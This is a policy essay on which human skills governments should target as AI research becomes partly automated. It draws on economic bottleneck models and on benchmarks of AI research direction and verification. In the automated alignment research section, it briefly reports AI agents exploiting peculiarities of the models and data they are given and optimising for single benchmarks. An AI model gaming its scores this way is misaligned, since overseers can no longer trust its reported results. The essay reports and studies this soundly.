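# Which human skills national talent strategies should target as AI development is partly automated

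## What is being automated in AI development, and what a talent strategy can change

A national talent strategy is a government's set of choices about whom to educate, admit, pay, vet and place to obtain the skills it needs. Governments wrote most of their strategies for artificial intelligence (AI) when people did nearly all the work of building AI systems. This is no longer true at the frontier AI companies, the firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that build the most capable general models. Anthropic's own model writes most of the company's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools and running code themselves, do much of the work. People still choose the goals, judge the results and answer for the outcome. Because AI development is now partly automated,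 a government with a limited budget has to work out which human skills are still worth paying for.

AI research and development here means the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable or safer, from data and code to experiments and training runs (the long computations in which a model learns). Some authors exclude safety work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes it, which makes sense for a government that may want to hire safety specialists.

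### The tasks

AI development work is usually divided between research scientists and research engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025 with company staff, officials and academics. It assigns discovery to the research scientist, who forms hypotheses, designs experiments, interprets unexpected results, ranks ideas and allocates computing power. The research engineer writes the code for an experiment, monitors the run, fixes it when it crashes, looks for efficiency gains and collects or generates data.

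Suppose a team wants to test whether a model learns mathematics better when it is trained on easy problems first. A scientist comes up with the idea, decides what comparison would test it, and argues that it deserves a week on a few hundred chips. An engineer then sorts the problems by difficulty, writes the training code, starts the run, and fixes it when it fails, even at night. If the trained model is better at geometry but worse at algebra, the scientist has to work out why. In practice the jobs overlap, and one person often does both.

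Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a small set of interviews from 2024, found that research needs both hypotheses and engineering, but researchers form hypotheses quickly and take longer to implement them. Automating the engineering can therefore free a large part of researchers' week while leaving them to decide what to try.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts over sixty tasks into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves and acknowledge that they are subjective. Their more important point for policy is that O*NET, the standard American catalogue of about 1,000 occupations, describes the closest match to an AI researcher so broadly that almost any software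 job would fit. A visa list or workforce survey built on such titles can't be used to distinguish people who launch training runs from people who decide which runs to launch.

### The ladder

Toner and colleagues arrange the same work as a ladder of four rungs:

1. Software and hardware engineering: coding, debugging, speeding up programs, managing computing clusters, designing chips.
2. Conducting experiments: implementing them, gathering the data and analysing it.
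3. Ideation: proposing experiments and working out what to take from the results.
4. Strategy and leadership: setting direction, ranking priorities and coordinating the whole.

The rungs run roughly from easier to harder to automate, and from needing little experience to needing a lot. There are exceptions, since designing a new software system can take more skill than running a simple experiment. Engineers do most of the work on the two lower rungs, and scientists do most of it on the two upper ones. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark (a standard scored test) for either of the upper rungs, and they warned that evidence of progress there might appear only shortly before full automation. This makes planning difficult for a government that works in five-year cycles.

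By late 2026 AI had reached the two lower rungs, though unevenly. OpenAI's November 2026 update to *Research acceleration* put the unaided success rate of the company's agents at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. AI had also partly reached the ideation rung. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers described working out ideas for the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with the company's coding agent. Strategy and leadership remained with people, who still set priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026).

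### Five candidate skills

Directing and verifying automated research is the candidate closest to daily laboratory work. Directing research means choosing the questions, setting the goals and measures of success, and deciding when to stop a project or change course. It depends heavily on research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. Directing research belongs on the ideation rung and the lower part of the strategy rung. Verification means checking whether AI-produced research is correct and fit for use. It has no rung of its own because code, experiments and ideas all need checking. Chan and colleagues suggest that as AI does more, human effort could shift towards confirming that experiments were designed and run correctly. AI-produced work already needs this kind of checking. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now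 complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that assignments which look finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. Whoever hands a job to an agent usually has to judge the result, so the two abilities go together, but a person with excellent taste may still be a careless checker.

Research leadership is broader. It means setting a research programme for an organisation, dividing computing power and staff among projects, and hiring and training researchers. Most of this work is on the top rung of the ladder, but hiring falls outside it. Toner and colleagues list hiring as a supporting function, along with raising money and buying or renting hardware.

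Safety and alignment expertise is the skill of making AI systems behave as intended, and of testing, monitoring and auditing them. The field has its own programmers, experimenters and programme heads, so it spans all four rungs of seniority. Automation can take over its lower rungs, as it does elsewhere.

Hardware and energy engineering covers designing, building and running chips, data centres and power supplies. CSET's ladder includes chip design and cluster management on its bottom rung, but chip factories, cooling plants and substations lie outside the research loop, the cycle in which ideas become experiments and results suggest new ideas. They can still stop the loop, because it needs computing power, which depends on buildings and electricity. In September, OpenAI called computing power another gating factor, one that may matter more as other limits fall away.

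Cleared personnel are people whom a government has vetted and authorised to handle secret information. Clearance is more a status than a skill, since it affects where an engineer can use her knowledge without adding to it. It too lies outside the research loop. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued in August 2026 that automated research will make model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) more valuable to foreign intelligence services. It wants American agencies to watch foreign AI developers more closely and to contract private specialists to help interpret what they collect. Few people both understand AI research and have clearance to read such material. A lack of these people would limit what a state can guard, use or understand well before it slowed a company's experiments.

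### The levers

A government can develop and recruit for these skills through education, visas, pay, fellowships, vetting and placement in public bodies, and some of these measures work much faster than others.

Education adds new people, but slowly. A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will finish in 2030, and OpenAI intends to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It may miss that date, but a degree designed around today's division of labour is risky even if it does. Visas can work faster because they admit people who already have the skills. Pay affects whether experts stay in public jobs once they have other offers. Fellowships fund people for a limited period in a new setting, so they suit scientists who could move from a neighbouring field. In vetting, a government controls how many people it processes and how long each one waits.

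Placement means putting skilled people in the public bodies that need them. IFP proposes doing this at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI evaluation body in the US Department of Commerce. Its plan would give CAISI 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, and would let it post some of those staff inside the frontier AI companies.

Staff also need computing power, which could quickly use up that budget. In October 2026, the agent use of an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile cost $23,000 a day at list prices, or $5.75 million over 250 working days. At that rate, CAISI's whole proposed budget would cover fewer than 15 such users, with nothing left for salaries. Chan and colleagues define oversight capacity, the ability to keep AI research under informed control, as expertise plus the resources to act on it. A talent strategy supplies the expertise and human labour,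 but the computing power needs separate funding.

### Why governments counted elite researchers

Older strategies mostly targeted a small group of top researchers, which was reasonable at the time. When people did all the work of AI development, a country's research output depended on how many of its people could do that work, and the best of them mattered most because good ideas were rare. Elite researchers were also easy to count. They sign papers and speak at a few large conferences, so analysts could count them by country and ministers could promise to increase the number.

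AI agents weaken the link between the number of researchers and the amount of research they produce. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The ratio had been below one until June, though an agent-workday is not equivalent to a human one. Governments also can't tell from a list of authors who caught the error in an agent's experiment, or who kept the data centre supplied with power. Counting researchers still has some value because many of the same people may turn out to be the best directors of automated research, but a government can't use the count to identify which of them will.

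### Four questions, and one job put through them

Any skill that a government thinks of buying should face the same four questions:

1. Does automation leave the need for the skill in place, or even raise it?
2. Is the supply small and slow to grow?
3. Can AI, or people with other training, substitute for it?
4. Can public policy change the supply?

A skill is a scarce capacity if AI development still needs it, few people have it, and neither AI nor money can quickly replace it. Whether policy can relieve the shortage is a separate question, because a government may be able to do very little about a real one.

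Need concerns the work as companies now do it, while substitution concerns what would happen if the people were absent. Automation can raise the need for people because the tasks that AI does worst take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become bottlenecks, the inputs that limit the overall pace when others are plentiful, as OpenAI describes in its September report. Progress can therefore be fast while the need for people remains strong. The evaluation group METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI mainly acting as a research assistant and people in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). It is hard for an outsider to judge how much those people contributed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR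 found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Now take a routine experiment programmer, someone who receives a researcher's plan, writes the code, launches the run, watches it and mends it.

AI companies still need this programmer, but less than before. OpenAI's agents handle most monitoring alone but complete only 35% of launches. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other system improvements. However, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The programmer's remaining work increasingly looks like supervising agents. Toner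 and colleagues suggest watching for companies that lay off entry-level research engineers while hiring research scientists, but warn that this signal may come late, since a firm can sideline people long before it dismisses them.

The supply of people who can do this job is relatively easy to increase, because ordinary programming courses teach the core of it and a competent software engineer from another industry could probably learn the rest in months.

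OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers whether they would rather have the newest internal model or a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024. According to Infobae, 27 chose the newest model. The sample is small and the researchers were judging their employer's product, but it is hard to attribute such a large majority to those two factors alone.

Policy could easily increase the supply of routine programmers, since scholarships and visas would produce thousands of them. The danger is that an official who looked only at what government can deliver would fund routine programming, even though it does badly on the other three questions.

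Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that lets them spot errors. If people learn to spot errors by doing routine programming, a country may have reason to keep teaching it after companies have stopped hiring for it.

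## What economic models predict will become scarce

AI can change what a skill is worth without doing any of the work that requires it. Economic models estimate how much value the remaining human tasks gain when they become bottlenecks. The models differ on how large this gain is and how long it lasts, and some imply that these tasks lose value if cheap AI work can make up for weak human judgement.

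### Amdahl's law

The simplest model comes from computer science, where Amdahl's law describes what engineers gain by speeding up only part of a computation. If a fraction f of the work goes k times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a hypothetical research project takes 100 hours: 80 for routine coding and experiments, 12 for directing the research, and 8 for checking the results. If agents do the routine part ten times as fast, it takes 8 hours. People still need 20 hours for the rest, so the project takes 28 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if agents did the routine part instantly, the project would be only five times as fast.

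Before automation, halving the checking time would have cut the project from 100 hours to 96 and raised the pace by about 4%. Now it cuts the project from 28 hours to 24 and raises the pace by about 17%. Doubling the agents' speed again would also save four hours, but the next doubling would save only two.

The law applies to research steps that a team does one after another. In practice, a researcher can direct one project while agents work on several others, and then the 20 hours she spends on each project limit her output. She reaches the fivefold ceiling even if the agents get no faster, and halving her checking time raises her output by 25%. The worked case is also based on checking taking no longer than it used to. If AI-produced work is so long or unusual that checking takes 24 hours instead of 8, the original project takes 44 hours and the speed-up drops to 2.3 times.

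### When AI can make up for judgement

Amdahl's law has a fixed recipe, in which extra coding never makes up for a missing hour of direction. Real research is more forgiving. A team with mediocre research taste and very cheap agents can try fifty ideas where a better team would have picked the best five. Economists allow for this with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (½J^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

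Y is research output, J is human judgement, E is automated execution, and the halves give the two inputs equal weight. The number ρ fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0 the recipe is fixed, as in Amdahl's law. Below 1 the inputs are poor substitutes, and above 1 they are close ones. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) contrasts ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) with ρ = 0.8 (σ = 5). Start from one unit of each input, and let automation raise execution to ten units:

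| | Output gained by doubling judgement, before automation | Output gained by doubling judgement, after automation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) | 33% | 83% |
| Close substitutes (σ = 5) | 48% | 13% |

When judgement and execution are poor substitutes, automation alone raises output from 1 to only 1.82, and doubling judgement then raises it to 3.33. When they are close substitutes, automation alone raises output to 5.05, and doubling judgement then adds just 0.65, still slightly more than the 0.48 it added before automation. If execution is ten times as plentiful because it costs a tenth as much, the next dollar spent on agents yields about six times as much research as a dollar spent on judgement when the two are close substitutes. When they are poor substitutes, the dollar spent on judgement yields ten times as much as the dollar spent on agents.

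In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model AI tools as replacing the skill of implementing an idea. But whether the tools make judgement more valuable depends on their type, so theory alone doesn't settle which case applies.

### Four pictures of automated research

Toner and colleagues found that participants in the CSET workshop repeatedly misunderstood each other because they expected automation to proceed in different ways.

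In the runaway scenario, AI at first adds perhaps 20% to productivity, then multiplies it by ten, a hundred and a thousand, because faster progress soon removes whatever stood in the way. Human involvement falls towards zero. The fizzle scenario begins the same way, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, so capabilities level off early even as AI does more of the work. In the Amdahl's law scenario, the whole industry resembles the 28-hour project. AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still devise new research programmes and operate data centres, so progress is limited to their pace. In the expanding pie scenario, research may go very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make.

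The pictures have different implications for the five candidate skills:

| Skill | Runaway | Fizzle | Amdahl's law | Expanding pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directing and verifying research | Valuable, but briefly | Valuable for finding a way past the plateau | The main bottleneck | Valuable, in changing forms |
| Research leadership | Shrinks to deciding whether to stop | Valuable for abandoning exhausted lines of work | A bottleneck | Valuable for moving people to new work |
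| Safety and alignment expertise | Most urgent, and mainly useful early | Steady need, less urgent | Steady need, with time to train people | Steady need, with new failures to study |
| Hardware and energy engineering | Essential until machines can do the building | Essential if more computing power is the way forward | A bottleneck | Essential |
| Cleared personnel | Must be in post beforehand | Modest need | Need grows gradually | Need grows, with frequent retraining |

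The value of being able to direct research varies more across the four scenarios than that of any other skill. Safety expertise is valuable in all four, but in the runaway scenario a government would have to hire the experts before it knew it needed them.

Current estimates don't rule out either extreme. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in an index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think the effect is growing. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability.

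### Weak links and O-rings

Several recent papers extend the Amdahl's law picture into a fuller theory. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy that produces both goods and ideas from "weak links", tasks that are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.3). Even if machines performed every task but one in unlimited quantity, total output would be no larger than the output of the remaining task.

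A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3%. If computing easily replaced other inputs, that share should have grown. This is decent evidence that computing doesn't easily replace other inputs in the economy as a whole, but the same may not be true of AI research, where companies can redesign the whole process around cheap execution.

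In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example that fits AI research well. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

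O-ring models, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, emphasize quality. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) multiplies the qualities of all the tasks in a job, so one badly done task lowers the quality of the whole job. Suppose a researcher scores 0.8 on each of direction, execution and checking, for a result of 0.51. If an agent takes over execution at 0.95 and she uses the time saved to raise her other two scores to 0.9, the result rises to 0.77. But if she directs at 0.9 and lets her checking slip to 0.3, the result is 0.26, which is lower than before she had the agent.

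In this model people can earn more under partial automation, because better machines raise the value of the tasks that remain. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that the common indices that count how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do overstate how many workers it will displace. Gans also notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, that employment may rise while wages fall if automation makes expertise less scarce. A ministry that sees companies hiring more people in a role should check what those workers are paid before assuming that the skill is scarce.

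AI may take over a task even when people do it better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) studies jobs made up of steps that depend on each other. A firm may give AI a step that people do better because AI already does the steps before and after it. A researcher might choose a setting slightly better than an agent does, but the improvement may not justify stopping the agent to ask her. The model fits existing patterns of automation, in which AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighbouring ones. If the model is right, people are less likely to be replaced in setting a project's goal or accepting its result than in the steps between.

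### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking will be the main limit on what AI can usefully do. In their model, a firm can safely hand a task to agents if automating it costs less than a worker's wage and checking the result costs less than the firm is willing to spend. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check are dangerous because competition gives firms a reason to automate them anyway.

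They write the cost of checking as

wage × time until feedback ÷ experience of the checker

A flawed choice of training data that shows up only after six weeks is expensive to check, even if an expert spends just a few hours on it, while a program that crashes within a minute is cheap to check. At a fixed wage, a checker with twice the experience halves the cost. But if wages rise faster than experience, better checkers make checking more expensive, and many firms will go without. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to check samples of AI work and the best experts to work where failure costs most. A public body that evaluates AI would have to compete for those experts.

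Economic models also give a reason for public funding of checking. When one company improves its checking, the tools and lessons help others too, but the company pays the full cost. Each company will therefore do less checking than would be best for everyone.

This scarcity has limits. Some results, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to check even when nobody understands how the AI reached them. Experts' corrections and audit logs are also good training data, so checkers help to automate their own jobs. In the model, their skill also fades as routine work disappears. Using AI to check AI is cheap but risky, because both may miss the same errors. All of this is theory, and the account of how firms ration experts is only a sketch.

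### Few people or many, and bottlenecks that move

None of these models shows how many people a government should train. Standard growth models treat researchers as interchangeable, and Tadepalli points out the absurd consequence that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a badly chosen question makes a whole project worthless, ten average directors can't replace an excellent one, whose choices matter more as more agents act on them. Tadepalli's own model still lets quantity make up for quality within a single task, so it can't be used to estimate how much an elite director is worth.

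A research programme needs only one good sense of direction, but the checking it needs probably grows with the amount of AI output. A country might therefore need dozens of outstanding research directors and thousands of competent checkers, and a single target for "AI talent" would hide that difference.

The bottleneck may also move from people to computing power. For example, the researcher who spends 20 hours on each project while agents run several at once might have a share of the computing cluster that can handle one project every 15 hours. Halving her checking time would bring her down to 16 hours per project and raise the pace by a quarter. Halving her time on direction too would bring her down to 10 hours, but the cluster would still take 15. Most of the second gain would be lost, and saving her more time would not raise the pace further.

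Electricity and construction can set the same kind of limit. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows how finite computing power can leave physical work to people, even if machines could in principle do it, because automating it would take too much computation. That strengthens the case for hardware and energy engineers.

### Is every bottleneck temporary?

A sceptic could accept all this and still refuse to fund any of it, arguing that companies will automate each bottleneck in turn. Automation is most profitable at bottlenecks. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, investment flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that economists have also built models in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

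Tadepalli quantifies this objection using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. In his central case, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the 20% of work left to people in the Amdahl example would shrink to just over 1% in 13 months.

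This calculation assumes that longer tasks are harder, which is doubtful for research direction. An experienced scientist may need only five minutes to see that an experiment isn't worth running, and that judgment can be harder to automate than a week of coding. Toner and colleagues describe a similar reply from people who expect slow progress, who argue that the tasks AI has mastered so far may be unusually easy to specify and grade, so rapid progress on them quickly leads to the next obstacle. The workshop found that each side could explain away contrary evidence, so new data may not settle the dispute ahead of time.

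The sceptic's point about temporary bottlenecks counts mainly against slow policies such as new degrees. Skills that relieve a temporary bottleneck can still be very valuable while it lasts, because in weak-link models the last human tasks hold back everything else until someone automates them.

### The missing measurement

Nearly all these conclusions depend on σ, and small differences in it have enormous effects. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share α of research tasks and has unlimited computing power to do them, people's remaining tasks still cap research at

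1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what people could do alone. With 80% of tasks automated, the cap is 5 when σ is 0, which is Amdahl's ceiling again. At the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, it is about 10. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 it is about 62, and at 0.83, the top of his range, it is roughly 13,000. A fivefold cap would make directors and checkers precious almost immediately, whereas a company with a cap of 13,000 would run out of computing power long before it reached it.

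Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily computing power can replace staff in AI research. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024 as wages and chip prices moved. Using raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means staff and computing power are close substitutes. The estimate fell to about zero, meaning that neither can replace the other, when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of the largest models.

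The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the researchers had to assume that every company kept the same ratio of research computing to training computing. They also counted staff as a single group and assumed that AI did none of the research. Even a precise answer would therefore have concerned people and chips, whereas a talent strategy needs to know how well AI agents replace human judgement.

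Company accounts could help to answer that. If companies pay for each input according to what it adds, judgement in the production function above starts with half of all research spending. After the tenfold rise in execution, judgement's share rises to 91% if the two are poor substitutes and falls to 14% if they are close ones. Chan and colleagues want companies to track the capital share of their research spending and how researchers use their time. Cunningham and colleagues ask for staff figures that separate researchers from engineers and senior from junior staff. Such figures would need careful reading, since a company may buy chips to serve customers or pay a star researcher to keep her from a rival, but they would at least show whether judgement's share was closer to 91% or 14%.

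## Tests of whether AI can choose and direct research

The continued value of people who direct research depends on whether cheap experiments can make up for poor judgement. Since 2025, several groups have tested AI on the decisions involved in directing research, and their results look contradictory when three kinds of decision are grouped together.

When the team wanted to know whether a model learns mathematics better by starting with easy problems, someone had to choose the problem, which meant deciding that the question was worth a week of computing. When the model got better at geometry and worse at algebra, someone had to choose the next step. If the team then decides to push the algebra score as high as possible, the rest is executing a set goal. That can still take a lot of ingenuity, but the team can now use the score to tell good ideas from bad ones.

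### Reaching a goal that someone else has set

AI is now far better than people at some work of this kind. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

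The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a gain in real training speed. The human figure is also the time needed to reach a modest target, so it can't be used to estimate what a person could achieve in a week. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same task is still very large. But the task requires almost no skill in directing research, because Anthropic set both the goal and the measure in advance.

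Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a project on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of getting a strong model to learn well from a weaker teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to oversee AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(P − W) / (S − W)

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares human researchers with AI agents at improving how well a strong model learns from a weak teacher. The measure is how much the strong model recovers of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, testing them and sharing results, and recovered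 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total and the researchers 14 person-days, so IFP's description of the time budgets as similar holds only for calendar time.

The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap when applied to mathematics and 47% when applied to coding. Their second-best method made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company tested only one method at that scale, so this is weak evidence that such methods fail there. The result fits Anthropic's observation that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

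People chose the problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. With these hints, the agents recovered more than four times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Without them, the agents all settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much. Prescribing a step-by-step workflow badly hurt their progress.

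*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied this approach to ten faults in model behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Teams of five agents proposed training methods for small open models and tested each with about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The agents looked for methods that raised scores on three to five safety benchmarks without damaging general ability. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the gains held on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

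For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The researchers could not revise their ideas after submitting them, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the safety score while preserving general ability. A researcher who saw that result would normally change the method and try again.

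Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Starting from a researcher's idea made no difference to the results. However, every run began with a survey of published research, so even the agents that chose their own direction were drawing on human ideas. When the team removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%, though a single run is weak evidence.

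People also chose the benchmarks in every run, and this choice may have mattered more than the first idea. When agents optimised for one benchmark instead of several, their methods didn't generalise. The agents could find a good method only after someone had worked out how to measure the fault.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers often have to choose what to do next without a score to guide them. To test models on this, Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its staff used Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had made a choice that sent the session off course. Anthropic gave various models only the work up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the model or the researcher had made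 the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

However, Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly. When it ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

Those two results allow a rough calculation. If a fraction w of a researcher's decisions are detours, the model will beat her on this share of all her decisions:

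0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

The model's choices would be better than the researcher's more often than not only if she went wrong on more than about two decisions in three (w ≈ 0.68). The model could still be useful as a second opinion, especially if she can recognise when she is stuck, but she would need the judgement to know when to overrule it.

Another weakness of the detour test is that nobody ran the models' suggestions, so the judge knew where the researcher's step had led but had to guess where the alternative would have gone. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided this by running the experiments that models proposed for eight set research problems. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a fixed coding agent does the programming, so a model gets no credit for being a better programmer. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some recently at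 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, to work under the same conditions without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is the computing power the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing power the model needed to reach it. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing power as the best expert. An average run by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, this efficiency measure has doubled about every three months, while the quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 15 months.

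This is strong evidence against building a talent strategy around day-to-day experimental judgement, though the tasks were unusually tidy, with one chip and fast, reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert's. With so few problems, that drop could be chance. The 0.54 figure also understates how the model would compare with people facing the same uncertainty, because the experts could see their scores.

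The experts kept one clear advantage over Claude Fable 5.1, which was in checking whether gains were real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a gain.

It was less clear that the experts had an advantage in originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system label 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions contained a new component either, so these results do not show that invention is what people still contribute.

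### Judging whole proposals

Picking a project is a bigger commitment than picking the next experiment, because a bad choice can waste months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

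Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was narrowly better than chance and the other models were indistinguishable from chance. Those other models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were at the frontier on general tests of agents, so being good at long tasks doesn't seem to be enough to give a model this kind of judgement.

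The 77% figure applies to pairs that the team had selected for being clear-cut. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. In some cases one of them had misread the proposal, but more often they disagreed about whether a technique would work or how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. At least among these ten people, human research taste is therefore real on some questions and close to random on others.

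The researchers also had a schedule that allowed only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right.

Some of the models' failures look fixable. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and the models tended to favour the more direct answer, despite instructions not to focus on directness. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs. Because this kind of tendency accounts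 for part of the 17-point human lead, governments shouldn't assume that the lead will last as long as a training programme.

### Why the detour test and TASTE seem to disagree

A model beat researchers 64% of the time in Anthropic's detour test, but the best model trailed researchers by 17 points in TASTE. The size of the decisions partly explains the difference. Someone choosing the next step in a debugging session has recent results to work from and will usually learn soon whether the step helped, while choosing between two proposals requires predicting what several months of work will produce and whether anyone will care about it.

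The tests also used different judges: a Claude model with hindsight in the detour test, and human researchers who had no results to look at in TASTE. A Claude judge might favour suggestions from other Claude models. Anthropic ran its test on the 127 strong moments partly to check for this, because a judge that always preferred the AI's answer would have preferred it there too.

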